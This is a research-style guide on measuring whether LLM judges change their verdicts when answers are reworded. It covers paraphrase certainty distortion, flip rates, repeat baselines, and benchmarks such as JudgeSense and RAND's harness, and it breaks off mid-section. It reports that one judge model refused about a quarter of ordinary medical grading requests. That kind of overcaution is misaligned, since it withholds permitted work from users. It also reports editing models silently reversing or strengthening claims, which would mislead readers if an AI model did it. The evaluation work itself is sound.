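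Of 20 models in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), only 8 favoured their own answers, while 9 disfavoured them and 3 were close to neutral. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) replaced a judge's own wrong answer with another model's wrong answer and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. On average, 89.6% of the apparent self-preference came from the judge's uncertainty about which answer was right.

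These studies measured which answers judges preferred, not how they decide whether two wordings are equivalent. In the most relevant one, *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025), disguising the wording of a judge's own answers reduced its harmful self-preference but didn't eliminate it, because the judge still agreed with the opinions in those answers. Similarly, a model that checks its own rewording applies the same reading of "may" that it used when rewording. Using a different model to check should help, but two models can make the same mistake, so people should still check a sample.

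### When the developer and the readers disagree

Suppose a developer says that E is as useful to patients as A because both are accurate, but patients say that E made them expect a large benefit. The patients' judgment should prevail, because the question is what patients understand from "by a third", and a developer can't change that by writing a definition.

The developer can still have the judge ignore such impressions and grade only accuracy, but then the developer shouldn't present the grade as a measure of usefulness to patients. If the grade is meant to measure usefulness, the rubric should cover what patients need from the answer, even if this makes the judge look worse.

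Readers' authority also has limits. Some patients might prefer F because they find "as any competent doctor will confirm" reassuring. They can report that reaction, but only people who can assess the trial can tell us whether it supports that claim.

### A procedure for certifying pairs

1. Before anyone runs the judge, the rubric's author writes down what it counts and how to treat foreseeable hard cases, such as "9" and "around 10".
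2. The tester recruits at least three certifiers, including people like the eventual readers and, for technical answers, an expert. The writer of the rewordings and the judge under test do not take part.
3. A few other readers each see only one version and note what it tells them. The certifiers receive these notes with both versions, which reduces the risk that Fisher describes.
4. Without seeing any verdicts, each certifier answers alone: "Does anything this rubric counts differ between the two versions? If so, what, and which version is better?" They may also answer "I can't tell."
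5. The tester records every answer. A pair is equivalent if everyone finds no difference, and different if everyone identifies the same difference and prefers the same version. All other pairs are contested.

Certifiers shouldn't see the verdicts, because someone who knows that the judge gave one version an 8 and the other a 5 will be tempted to look for a difference that explains the gap.

*Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) used a similar check for reworded questions. Five people decided whether two questions "ask the exact same thing", so that either could replace the other without changing the answer. A stricter version kept a pair only if several models also agreed unanimously. The main findings held under both standards. Repeating an analysis with a stricter standard can show whether a result depends on a few doubtful pairs.

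The tester should report contested pairs separately and not count changed verdicts on them as the judge's errors. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) supports this separation. Its 13 models agreed with a person about 89% of the time on texts that two other people had labelled alike, but only 66% of the time on texts they had labelled differently. Much of the disagreement therefore came from the texts or the instructions, not from faults peculiar to the models. Discussing each contested pair until everyone agrees would hide this information, though it would make the dataset tidier.

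Two certifiers who agreed as often as Dolan and Brockett's raters would leave about 160 of 1,000 pairs contested, and a third certifier would usually add more. A developer could keep adding certifiers until the pairs that reflect worst on the judge were contested. The tester should fix the number of certifiers in advance and report both how many pairs were contested and how often the judge changed its verdict on them.

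## Write the reworded answers and check them

Certifying a pair takes several people's time, so a tester should choose rewording methods that rarely change what the rubric counts, and discard obvious failures before the certifiers see them. Researchers developed many of these methods for questions, but a broken term or a lost hedge does the same damage in an answer.

### Ways to produce a rewording

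Templates that change only the layout, for example by adding blank lines or indentation, are the safest way to preserve meaning, but they test only how a judge responds to layout. *perturber* (Tran, 2026) describes 68 automatic edits and reports how often the model Llama 3.3 70B classified the edited text as keeping its meaning. The rate was 100% for formatting edits, 74% for word-level edits such as typos and synonyms, and 15% for edits that change the content.

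Synonym substitution changes the words but keeps the structure. It works badly on technical terms, which often have no true synonym. In *Same Meaning, Different Scores*, Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) told a model to preserve specialist terms when rewording test questions, but it still changed "Hierarchy of needs" to "Ladder of necessities" in a question about Abraham Maslow. In *AgentRobustBench* (2026), "standard deviation" became "variance measure", although the variance is the square of the standard deviation. A model audited 50 rewordings of this type and rated none of them as changing the intent.

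Syntactic transformation keeps the words and changes the grammar. Kostić and colleagues used a parser, a program that identifies the parts of a sentence, to decide which changes were possible. They allowed a switch from active to passive only if the sentence had a subject and a direct object, the subject wasn't "it" and the main verb wasn't "have". A model then rewrote the sentence. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test, 23 models lost an average of 7.7 percentage points of accuracy after synonym substitution and 1.6 points after syntactic changes. Kostić and colleagues conclude that models depend heavily on surface wording, but broken terms like Maslow's could explain part of the larger drop. Syntactic changes can still shift the emphasis, which matters if the rubric covers relevance.

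Back-translation means translating a text into another language and then back. In *Lost in Translationese?* (2023), back-translated sentences scored higher for similarity to the originals than the output of paraphrase models that are now old. *NAP at SemEval-2023 Task 3* (2023) found that back-translation loses some information, and that whether a persuasive technique survives depends on the technique and the language pair. A tester therefore can't assume that an appeal to authority, like the one in wording F of the stroke answer, will survive.

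People can also reword answers by hand. In *BLEU might be Guilty but References are not Innocent* (2020), linguists read a sentence several times, then changed as much as they could without changing its meaning. When a sentence had several versions, one was chosen based on ratings of how well each kept the meaning. This is slow, so most testers will instead ask a language model, which can write fluent paraphrases in seconds but often changes how certain a text sounds.

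### How often paraphrases change certainty

Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this change. Let c(x) be the certainty that a text x expresses, from 0 to 1. If a model turns x into y, the change in certainty is

δ(x, y) = c(y) − c(x)

Certainty distortion is the share of pairs for which δ is not zero. A positive δ means the model made the text more certain.

Since nobody can measure c(x) directly, the researchers compared the two texts in each pair. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini saw them labelled only as A and B, described what made each sound certain or uncertain, and chose one of five answers from "clearly A" to "clearly B", with "no clear difference" in the middle. It then did the same with the order reversed. If both runs favoured the same text by different amounts, the researchers kept the weaker answer. They counted a tie if the runs favoured different texts.

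To check this method, 129 people compared certainty in 240 pairs. They agreed rather poorly, with a Krippendorff's alpha of about 0.25, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The model's answers had an average rank correlation of 0.47 with the human consensus, compared with 0.34 for an individual annotator. The model can therefore stand in for one annotator, though one annotator is a weak standard for this task.

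Five models then reworded 397 sentences reporting scientific findings and 800 sentences from radiology reports. The table shows the percentage of outputs in which certainty changed.

| Model | Findings, paraphrased | Findings, as news | Radiology, paraphrased | Radiology, simplified for patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.4-nano | 37.5 | 44.3 | 25.8 | 12.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 48.1 | 74.8 | 29.1 | 20.1 |
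| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.2 | 75.3 | 24.3 | 26.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 43.1 | 57.7 | 31.1 | 18.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0 | 69.3 | 38.3 | 26.0 |

On the scientific findings, the Claude, Gemini and Qwen models raised certainty 1.5 to 2 times as often as they lowered it, while the other two raised and lowered it about equally often. On the radiology sentences, every model except Llama raised certainty more often than it lowered it. For example, "The cardiac silhouette appears top normal in size" became "The heart is a normal size."

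Larger models were not reliably better at preserving certainty. Claude Opus 4.7 changed it in 27.4% of its radiology paraphrases, barely less than the much smaller Haiku. Repeated paraphrasing made the problem worse in radiology, where Haiku had raised the certainty of 20% of the sentences after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A tester who wants several rewordings should therefore make each one from the original answer.

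Better instructions helped only a little. Belem and colleagues first told the models to keep the meaning, then added an instruction to include nothing unsupported, and finally added one to keep the certainty. With all three instructions, the average distortion in paraphrases of scientific findings fell from 50.6% to 40.1%. Increases and decreases became about equally common, but this balance doesn't help a tester, because a flip rate counts changes in both directions.

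These percentages include slight differences in certainty, which people often disagree about. Three of the researchers labelled 150 pairs from a separate set, in which models had deliberately raised, lowered or preserved the certainty. Their agreement (kappa) was about 0.74 for the raised and lowered versions, but only 0.22 for the versions meant to be equally certain. The comparing model also made some doubtful choices, such as rating "difficult to determine whether or not there is fluid" as clearly more certain than a radiology sentence saying that fluid around the heart "would be difficult to exclude". Still, 40% is far too high for a tester to assume that paraphrases preserve certainty, even if some careful readers would accept some of the paraphrases it counts.

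Journalists also changed how certain the findings sounded in 23.9% of their news versions, as measured by the same method, though they had more context and weren't trying to paraphrase exactly.

### Other changes that editing models make

Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found that models can change much more than certainty. They compared students' own revisions of 86 essays written in 2021 about self-driving cars with those by three language models. Some instructions asked the models for general improvements, while others asked only for minimal edits or grammar corrections.

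One student wrote that "the perks do not outweigh the persistent cons" and that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". A Claude Haiku model, asked to correct the grammar, reversed the comparison by writing that "the drawbacks do not outweigh the benefits". It also dropped "perhaps" and added that the country would be ready once it could introduce the cars efficiently.

Even when told to make minimal edits, the models used 40–87% more adjectives and 31–56% fewer pronouns. The students' own revisions typically changed the share of any part of speech by less than 5%. The models also received an expert's suggestions for improving each essay, which may have prompted some changes in content, so the study does not test paraphrasing alone. It does show that telling a model to fix only the grammar does not reliably prevent other changes.

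### What bad pairs do to the flip rate

Suppose a tester asks a model for 1,000 paraphrases and treats them all as equivalent. The rubric covers certainty, and 400 of the paraphrases change how certain the answer sounds. The judge changes its verdict on 30% of those 400 and on 10% of the other 600. These figures are invented, though the 40% rate of changed certainty is close to the best average Belem and colleagues achieved with their paraphrasing instructions.

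The tester counts 120 + 60 = 180 changed verdicts, a flip rate of 18%. But the judge's flip rate on equivalent pairs is only 10%, and two thirds of the changed verdicts come from pairs that were never equivalent. In general, if q is the share of bad pairs, a the flip rate on them and b the flip rate on equivalent pairs, the observed flip rate is

F = qa + (1 − q)b

Bad pairs can also make the worse of two judges look better. Suppose a second judge ignores certainty and flips on 15% of all pairs, whether or not they are equivalent. Its observed flip rate looks better than the first judge's 18%, even though it makes more mistakes on equivalent pairs.

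An imperfect check still helps. If it removes 80% of the bad pairs and wrongly removes 20% of the good ones, 80 bad and 480 good pairs remain. If its flip rates stay the same, the first judge flips on 24 of the bad pairs and 48 of the good ones, or about 13% of the 560. A third of those flips still come from bad pairs, so the tester needs to know how many bad pairs got through.

If the rubric covered only spelling, the 400 paraphrases might well be equivalent, and 18% would be the right figure.

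### What automatic checks miss

Many testers filter paraphrases by embedding similarity, but this can fail badly. Belem and colleagues had models reword sentences to raise or lower the certainty of a finding, and the median similarity to the original was still close to 1. A similarity threshold would therefore accept most of these sentences.

Another check is whether a reworded question still has the same correct answer. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) applied this check to questions with typos, missing small words, and merged or split words. A model flagged only 5 of 2,400 questions as having lost information needed for the answer, and its labels matched those of human experts on 94% of the items they also labelled. The failures involved expressions such as "greater than", where a small change can alter the logic. The 99.8% success rate is consistent with the findings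 on certainty, because a question can keep its correct answer while its tone or certainty changes.

Models are better at spotting some errors than others. Klein (2026), in *Decodability Is Not Validity*, used two models to check edits to reviews and biographies for an experiment on the internal workings of language models. To test these two checkers, Klein planted an error in edits that both had approved. The table shows how often they approved the edits again.

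| Planted error | One checker, gpt-oss-120b | Both checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion reversed | 12–14% | 6–8% |
| Opinion made clearly stronger or weaker | 58–68% | 16–18% |
| Minor fact changed | 52–90% | 52–88% |

The ranges cover different sets of texts, with 50 edits for each error in each set. The approval rule deliberately allowed minor changes of meaning, so the last row partly reflects the instructions. Requiring both models to approve is safer but discards good pairs. On restaurant reviews that people had also labelled, this requirement raised the share of sound edits from 83% to 94% but rejected half of the sound ones.

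A simple program can sometimes prevent changes in meaning that a prompt can't. Chen and colleagues asked a model to pad sentences with harmless filler, and it added phrases such as "as is well known", which claims a consensus much as wording F does. In 67.4% of 46 cases, most annotators thought the sentence's claim had changed. Three revisions of the prompt didn't solve the problem, but a program that checked for a fixed list of such phrases reduced the figure to 10.9%.

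### A checklist for each pair

The tests of entailment described earlier find many differences, but a tester with hundreds of pairs needs a shorter routine.

| Check | Example of a failure | What software can do | What a person should decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numbers | "30 of 1,000" becomes "30 of 100" | List every figure and unit in both versions | Whether different figures, as in A and D, state the same facts |
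| Negation | "Did not cause bleeding" loses its "not" | Find words such as "no", "not" and "never" | Whether a substitute such as "failed to" has the same force |
| Hedges | "May reduce" becomes "reduces" | Find listed hedges and compare certainty in both orders | Whether a slight difference counts |
| Attribution | "The trial found" disappears | List the source given for each claim | Whether the change adds or removes authority |
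| Scope | "Treated patients" becomes "everyone" | List the people, times and conditions that each claim covers | Whether the context still supplies a missing limit |
| Added or lost claims | "As any competent doctor will confirm" appears | List and match the claims in both versions | Whether the extra or missing claim matters under the rubric |
| Tone | "Had a stroke" becomes "fell victim to a stroke" | Flag loaded words | How the intended readers take the wording |

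A failed check matters only if the rubric covers what changed.

Software can do most of the checking of numbers, since a program will find every digit. Negation needs more care because, although Klein's checkers caught most reversed opinions, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) found that models often give the same answer to a question and to its negated version. A program should therefore search for negative words first, and a person should then read any pair in which those words differ.

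A change in scope is easy to overlook because the missing words are often short. In Klein's example, a model removed the first person from "the worst movie I have ever seen" and produced "the worst movie ever seen". This widened the claim from the films one viewer has seen to every film anyone has seen. Models also tend to widen scope when they summarise. *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research* (2025) found that the odds of a broad generalisation were nearly five times as high in models' summaries as in human-written ones.

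People should read every pair that the software flags and a random sample of those it passes. If they read 100 passed pairs and find no bad ones, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of the passed pairs are bad. If they find ten, the software isn't good enough, and people need to read the rest. The certifiers then make the final decision on the pairs that remain.

### Write a second set that changes the meaning

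To measure over-invariance as well as over-sensitivity, the tester needs pairs in which the correct verdict changes in a known direction.

Chen and colleagues built such a set for judges that decide whether a claim goes beyond its evidence. One model wrote small edits, such as deleting a hedge, adding "substantially" or widening the population. A model from another family checked that each edit made only the intended change. Three people then decided whether one version claimed more than the other, without knowing which was the edit. Judges from other model families saw the pairs only after these steps.

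The human check removed many edits that had passed the model's check. Most people agreed with the intended direction for 246 of the 288 edits. They confirmed 49 of 51 added intensifiers and 48 of 58 deleted hedges, but only 26 of 45 edits meant to turn a single observation into a general truth, often because the claim hadn't really changed. If those failed edits had stayed in, a judge that correctly kept its verdict would have looked over-invariant.

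Dev and colleagues used a model to edit records of AI agents at work so that the agents broke the rubric. People had to correct at least one message in 14 of 16 records, mainly because the model's safety training made it less likely to write the bad behaviour. When the edits were meant to improve the agents' behaviour, people had to correct only 2 of 16.

The equivalent pairs and the meaning-changing pairs should use edits of similar size. If every equivalent pair has a new layout and every meaning-changing pair has a new conclusion, the test won't show whether a judge notices small but important changes. For the stroke answer, a tester could change "may reduce" to "might reduce" for an equivalent pair and to "will reduce" for a meaning-changing pair. Each edit replaces one word, but only "will" should lower the grade for certainty.

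Some edits should also improve the answer, such as restoring the "may" that C lacks, to catch a judge that marks down every edited answer. Paraphrases that failed the checklist can be added to the second set if the certifiers agree on which version is better, but many change several things at once, which makes it harder to tell what the judge missed.

The tester can also use the second set to check the certifiers. Nearly all the real paraphrases in Romanou and colleagues' study earned top marks, so they mixed deliberately poor ones into the items their annotators rated, at about 5% of the sample. If a certifier approves "will reduce" as equivalent to "may reduce" under a rubric for certainty, the tester should recheck that person's other approvals.

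## Count verdict changes against the judge's own inconsistency

Suppose a tester runs a judge on 200 certified pairs, and 30 verdicts differ between the two wordings. Rewording may not have caused all 30 changes, because the judge might have changed some of those verdicts if it had read the original answers again.

### Flip rate, score shift and ranking change

The flip rate is the share of items on which the verdict differs between two wordings:

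F = (number of answers x for which J(x) ≠ J(Tx)) / n

where n is the number of answers. It suits labels and preferences, where any change alters the outcome. It works less well for scores, because it counts a move from 7 to 8 the same as a move from 1 to 10.

The score shift is the average of J(Tx) − J(x). It shows whether a wording tends to raise or lower grades, which matters most when the judge's scores train another model. But if a judge raises half the grades by two points and lowers the other half by two, the shift is zero even though every grade has changed. A tester should therefore also report the average size of the changes, ignoring their direction.

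Ranking change is a useful measure when people use the verdicts to rank models or students. One simple way to calculate it is the share of pairs that swap places. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, Ayyagari (2026) ran judges ten times on identical inputs and found that rankings can stay the same while individual verdicts change. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a flip rate of 4.9% on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 prompts, but its top three, top five and every other top group of models were the same in all ten runs. For two Claude Sonnet judges, the top three or top five changed in roughly half of the comparisons between runs.

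Random flips tend to average out over hundreds of prompts, but a consistent preference for one model's phrasing does not. A tester who cares about rankings should therefore reword only one model's answers and check whether its rank changes.

Published flip rates are not always comparable because the term can be defined in different ways. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, ran each comparison 50 times and defined the flip rate as the share of runs that disagreed with the most common verdict. Flip rate can also mean how often two runs chosen at random disagree. If there are only two possible verdicts, a judge with a 14% flip rate by Yagubyan's definition has a rate of 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 24% by this one.

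### Why the judge must read identical text twice

The repeat baseline is the flip rate when the judge is given exactly the same text twice. A language model usually picks each next word partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At a temperature of zero, the model should always pick the most probable word and so give the same verdict every time.

Even at temperature zero, a judge may not give the same verdict each time it sees the same input. Ayyagari ran four judges at temperature zero on one cloud platform, and their flip rates ranged from 0.13% to 9.7%. Ayyagari suspects the cause is small rounding differences that arise when a service processes many requests together, but did not test this.

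In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four small open models each compared 100 pairs of answers twice in the same order, and none changed a verdict. When the researchers swapped the order of the answers, each model changed between 19 and 47 verdicts. Repeat runs that measure a judge's inconsistency should therefore keep the order fixed. Yagubyan shuffled it between runs, so the average flip rate of 13.6% for two OpenAI models partly reflects sensitivity to order.

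Raising a judge's temperature can reduce its consistency as much as rewording its instructions. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) gave judges five versions of the same grading instructions at a temperature close to zero. Agreement (kappa) across the versions averaged 0.40, compared with 0.89 over five runs with unchanged instructions. When they raised the temperature to 0.7, agreement over runs with unchanged instructions fell to 0.39. A tester who had used that temperature without measuring agreement over repeated runs could have blamed the wording for disagreement caused only by randomness.

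A baseline for one criterion may not apply to another. *Rating Roulette* (2025) had judges score summaries several times and found that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen 3 were quite consistent on coherence but very inconsistent on fluency. The tester needs to measure the baseline with the same judge, rubric, settings and answers as the rewording test.

### The JudgeSense formula

JudgeSense, the benchmark by Bellibatlu and colleagues, builds the baseline into its main measure:

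ΔJSS = JSS(para) − JSS(rep)

JSS(para) is the share of items on which the judge gives the same verdict under two wordings, and JSS(rep) is the share on which it gives the same verdict to an exact repeat. The difference, ΔJSS = JSS(para) − JSS(rep), is negative when the judge changes its verdict more often on rewordings than on repeats. For example, a judge that flips on 15% of rewordings and 9% of repeats has a ΔJSS of 0.85 − 0.91 = −0.06.

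The September 2026 version covers 25 judges and 880 items. Each judge evaluates each item four times, twice under each of two wordings. The table shows the average loss of agreement.

| Task | Verdict | Items | Loss from rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary | 1 to 5 | 250 | 0.181 |
| Factual accuracy of a statement | Yes or no | 250 | 0.057 |
| Which response is better | A or B | 130 | 0.045 |
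| Which passage is more relevant | A or B | 250 | 0.034 |

JudgeSense rewords only the instruction, so these losses don't show how often judges change their verdicts when someone rewords an answer. The method also works for reworded answers, as long as people have certified them as equivalent to the originals.

Bellibatlu and colleagues treated a loss below 0.02 as too small to matter, though they chose that threshold after seeing the first judge's results. The 25 judges came from only eight vendors, one of which supplied seven. Models from one vendor share much of their training, so seven similar results from them are weaker evidence than seven from unrelated models. After they adjusted for this, coherence and factual accuracy still had losses clearly above the threshold, but preference and relevance did not.

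### How noise hides sensitivity

Subtracting the baseline can make an erratic judge look robust. On coherence, one DeepSeek judge gave the same score under two wordings 62.8% of the time and the same score to an exact repeat 63.0% of the time, a loss of only 0.002. Its agreement on exact repeats was already so low that the test could hardly detect an effect of wording.

The algebra is short for a judge that returns pass or fail. Let p be the probability that it passes the first wording of an answer and q the probability that it passes the second. Verdicts on the two wordings differ with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two verdicts on the first wording differ with probability 2p(1 − p), and two on the second with probability 2q(1 − q). Subtracting the average of the two repeat rates leaves

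excess flip rate = (p − q)²

If a judge always passes one wording and always fails the other, the excess is 1. If it passes one wording 70% of the time and the other 30%, the excess is only 0.16, even though the second wording lowers the student's chance of passing by 40 percentage points.

A tester should repeat both wordings, because the judge may be steadier on one than on the other. The formula squares the difference between p and q, so any difference, in either direction, produces some excess. Showing that the excess isn't zero is therefore a weak result, and the tester should ask whether it is large enough to matter.

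Bellibatlu and colleagues handled noisy judges by excluding judge-task pairs with repeat agreement below 0.90, which removed 11 of 98. Excluding them makes the paper's largest result look larger, since the coherence loss is 0.158 with every judge included. A better solution, if the budget allows, is to run each wording many times and compare the pass rates directly. Yagubyan found that a majority vote needed 11 runs on average to have a 95% chance of matching the majority of all 50 runs, and 15 for the least stable questions.

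The software around a judge can also add noise. When Bellibatlu and colleagues ran Claude Haiku 4.5 through an agent harness, a program that sent it items in batches of fifty, its repeat agreement on coherence fell from 0.998 to 0.684. Its measured loss from rewording shrank from 0.206 to 0.124, even though agreement between wordings also fell. The tester should therefore measure a judge in the software that will run it.

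### A "paraphrase" that reversed yes and no

Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew an earlier version of JudgeSense after reviewers found serious faults. One instruction asked whether a response was accurate, while its supposed paraphrase asked whether the response contained errors. That version counted a judge as inconsistent when it correctly answered "yes" to the first and "no" to the second.

Including the reversed instruction produced almost the same flip rate for every judge. This suggested a problem with the pairs, because judges that differ in other ways are unlikely to share one weakness to the same degree. If every judge flips equally often on a set of reworded answers, the tester should recheck the pairs before blaming the judges.

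The old version also put the correct answer first in every comparison, so a judge that always chose the first answer got a perfect score. The new version shows each pair of answers in both orders, and a program checks that the two instructions call for the same labels in the same direction. But no independent reviewer has checked whether the instructions in each of its 40 pairs call for the same judgment. "Factually correct" and "accurate" are probably synonyms, but some of the measured loss could come from pairs that are less similar in meaning.

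### How many answers a test needs

In the earlier example of the tester with 200 pairs, the judge changed its verdict on 30 of the rewordings, or 15%. Suppose it also changed its verdict on 18 of the 200 exact repeats, or 9%. The difference is 6 percentage points, but another sample of answers would give a somewhat different figure.

If the repeats and the rewordings came from two independent samples of answers, the standard error of the difference would be

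√(0.09 × 0.91/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) = 0.032

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors each way, so it runs from about −0.3 to 12.3 points. The result is compatible with no effect of wording and with a large one. With four times as many answers (800) and the same percentages, the interval would be half as wide, from about 2.8 to 9.2 points.

Using the same answers for both tests can narrow the interval without any extra answers. The tester then records, for each answer, whether the repeat changed the verdict and whether the rewording did. The counts might look like this:

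| | Rewording changed the verdict | Rewording did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat changed the verdict | 12 | 6 | 18 |
| Repeat did not | 18 | 164 | 182 |
| Total | 30 | 170 | 200 |

The 12 answers that flipped in both tests and the 164 that flipped in neither don't help to separate wording from noise. The comparison depends on the 18 that flipped only after rewording and the 6 that flipped only on the repeat. If b and c are those two counts, the standard error is

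√(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = √(24 − 0.72) / 200 = 0.024

The interval now runs from about 1.3 to 10.7 points, which excludes zero. The totals are the same as before, so the improvement comes entirely from knowing which answers flipped.

Pairing narrows the interval only if the same answers tend to flip in both tests. If no answer had flipped in both, b and c would be 30 and 18, and the interval would run from −0.7 to 12.7 points, slightly wider than the one for independent samples. But overlap is likely, because judges' verdicts change mostly on close calls. Ayyagari found that Gemini 2.5 Pro's flip rate was about 5% overall but about 40% on the items where its verdict ever changed. In Yagubyan's study, roughly three in ten questions produced no flips in 50 runs, while a similar number had flip rates above 20%.

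A tester with five rewordings of each of 40 answers also has 200 pairs, but they contain less information than 200 pairs from 200 different answers. If the judge's verdict on an answer is unstable, it may flip on all five rewordings. JudgeSense accounts for this grouping with a bootstrap. It draws items at random, allowing repeats, keeps all the verdicts on each item together, and recalculates the difference. It does this 2,000 times and reports the range containing the middle 95% of the results.

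The tester must also decide in advance how to treat replies that contain no verdict. JudgeSense counts a garbled reply as a disagreement but leaves out items that the judge refused to assess. On medical passages about COVID-19, Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 24.7% of requests, and its replies were garbled 32.7% of the time under one set of wordings and 12.2% under the other. Much of its apparent sensitivity to wording was therefore a failure to answer in the required format, which is a separate fault from changing its verdict.

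### Why scores flip more than labels

A judge with a ten-point scale has nine boundaries between scores, while a pass-or-fail judge has one. Suppose each judge first gives an answer an unrounded quality rating, then either rounds it to a whole score or compares it with a pass mark. Suppose also that these ratings are spread evenly from 0.5 to 10.5, and that a rewording raises each by 0.3. On the ten-point scale, the score changes for answers rated less than 0.3 below a boundary, which is 9 × 0.3 / 10 = 27% of answers. With one pass mark, the verdict changes for only 3%. The ten-point judge changes its verdict nine times as often, even though the rewording shifted both judges' ratings equally.

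Bellibatlu and colleagues tested this by converting their coherence scores into two labels, high (4 and 5) and low (1 to 3). The loss fell from 0.181 to 0.074, so more than half of it came from the width of the scale, though a different cutoff would have given a different figure. Coherence still had the largest loss of the four tasks, so it may also be harder to judge consistently.

A low flip rate on labels can also come from chance. A judge that passes 90% of answers at random gives the same label twice 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time. Subasic and colleagues found that judges gave identical verdicts across reworded instructions on 32% of yes-or-no items and 14% of items with scores. After correction for chance, agreement was slightly lower on the yes-or-no items (0.21) than on the scored items (0.28).

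The best choice depends on how people will use the grade. If students see marks out of ten, the flip rate and the average size of the change both matter. If students only pass or fail, the tester should apply the pass mark first and then count flips in the result. Switching to labels just to lower the flip rate would hide the judge's drift without reducing it.

### RAND's paired tests

The Judge Reliability Harness, a free program that Dev and colleagues built at the research organisation RAND, contains the paired tests described earlier. Its consistency tests paraphrase an answer, change its layout or length, or repeat it exactly. In its discrimination tests, the grade should change.

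They tested four judges (GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick) on material that included student essays from the PERSUADE collection and responses from two safety benchmarks, HarmBench and FORTRESS. The table shows the average share of grades that matched the expected grade.

| Material | Exact repeats | Paraphrases | Rewritten to deserve the opposite label |
|---|---|---|---|
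| PERSUADE essays, scored 1 to 6 | 37.5% | 60.0% | Not tested |
| HarmBench, two labels | 68.2% | 71.7% | 63.3% |
| FORTRESS, two labels | 83.3% | 57.5% | 50.0% |

The harness compares each grade with an expected label, not with the judge's earlier verdict, so a judge that gives the same wrong grade twice fails the repeat test. These figures therefore mix accuracy with consistency and aren't flip rates.

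The lowest paraphrase result was 40%. Dev and colleagues attribute it to Gemini 2.5 Pro on the student essays, but their own breakdown lists it under FORTRESS and gives a range of 50% to 70% for paraphrased essays. In either case, it probably represents four correct grades out of ten, because most of their tests used ten samples. A standard 95% interval for four out of ten runs from about 12% to 74%.

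Even a reliable 40% on the essays would be hard to interpret. PERSUADE contains essays by pupils aged roughly 11 to 18, which the judge grades on writing quality, and GPT-4o mini wrote the paraphrases. If it turned a twelve-year-old's clumsy sentence into a smooth one, the essay deserved a higher grade, and a judge that kept the original grade would have been over-invariant. Reviewers accepted the paraphrases without edits, but they were checking that the meaning had stayed the same, which doesn't rule out a change in writing quality.

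The essay results also don't show that paraphrasing made the judges less accurate. The judges matched the expected score more often on paraphrases than on exact copies, though that is more likely due to the tiny samples than to any benefit of rewording. Their scores were off by an average of 0.95 points on paraphrases and 0.83 on exact copies. Gemini looked worse on paraphrases, off by 1.2 points against 0.4, but two of the other three judges did better on them.

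FORTRESS, which covers dangerous requests about national security and public safety, gives stronger grounds for concern. The judges matched the expected label on 83% of repeats but only 58% of paraphrases. On answers rewritten to deserve the opposite label, they matched it only half the time, no better than guessing. This suggests that they changed verdicts when only the wording changed and also missed changes in substance. But each test had only ten samples, so the result is worth investigating rather than conclusive. The paraphrasing model may also have softened some of the dangerous content.

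Pairing the two kinds of test is still a good idea because a judge can do well on one and worse on the other. In the harness's results on AgentHarm, a set of records of AI agents at work, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the expected grade to 15 of 16 records edited to follow the rubric but only 11 of 16 edited to break it. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed the opposite pattern, with 12 of 16 and 14 of 16. Both judges got 26 of 32 right overall, so a single average would have made them look equally good.

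### Discrimination tests need a baseline too

Random flips make a judge look inconsistent on equivalent pairs and sensitive to real differences on pairs that aren't equivalent. A judge with a repeat flip rate of 9% will change about 9% of its verdicts on altered answers even if it never detects the alterations.

*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) separated these cases by direction. One small model wrote two responses to each of 493 items, one meant to satisfy a rubric and one meant to violate it. Another small model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged each response separately. It labelled both correctly in 37.7% of pairs and both wrongly in 17.8%. In the remaining 44.4%, it gave the two responses the same label.

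A judge that labeled each response by coin toss would get both labels right in 25% of pairs and both wrong in another 25%. Qwen did only slightly better than that. Counting every changed label as a success would have given it a 55.5% success rate, even though nearly a third of those changes were in the wrong direction. Stronger judges should do better, but the same calculation applies to them.

### Two studies that found little effect

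Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, asked judges to read 30-step records of AI agents that had failed at a task and to name the step where each agent went wrong. Another model then paraphrased the agent's reasoning at the faulty step in 285 of these records. People reviewed 60 of the paraphrases and rated 56 as equivalent to the original and 4 as slightly different.

Accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4.1 gained 1.4 percentage points (interval −2.2 to 4.9), and Claude Sonnet 5 gained 0.4 (interval −2.7 to 3.5). This is good evidence that the paraphrases did not make either judge much less accurate.

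The small change in accuracy is weaker evidence that the verdicts were stable. GPT-4.1 named a different step in 44 of the 285 records, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so, or gave an unusable answer, in 46. These are flip rates of about 15% and 16%. Accuracy barely changed because the gains and losses largely cancelled out. For GPT-4.1, 12 right answers became wrong, 16 wrong answers became right, and the other 16 changed from one wrong step to another.

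The verdict changes might be ordinary noise, since a judge with 30 possible answers has many ways to give a different one when rerun. As a control, Xu and Gao paraphrased the step before the error instead, which changed 37 of GPT-4.1's answers and 46 of Claude's. The wording of the faulty step therefore had no special influence. But they don't report rerunning the judges on identical records, so we can't tell how many answers would have changed without a paraphrase.

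The other study, *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), asked seven models the same questions using 12 prompt templates, which led the models to phrase their answers differently. It then scored the answers both with a model judge and with simpler mechanical methods, such as matching text against the correct answer or checking which option the answering model assigned the highest probability.

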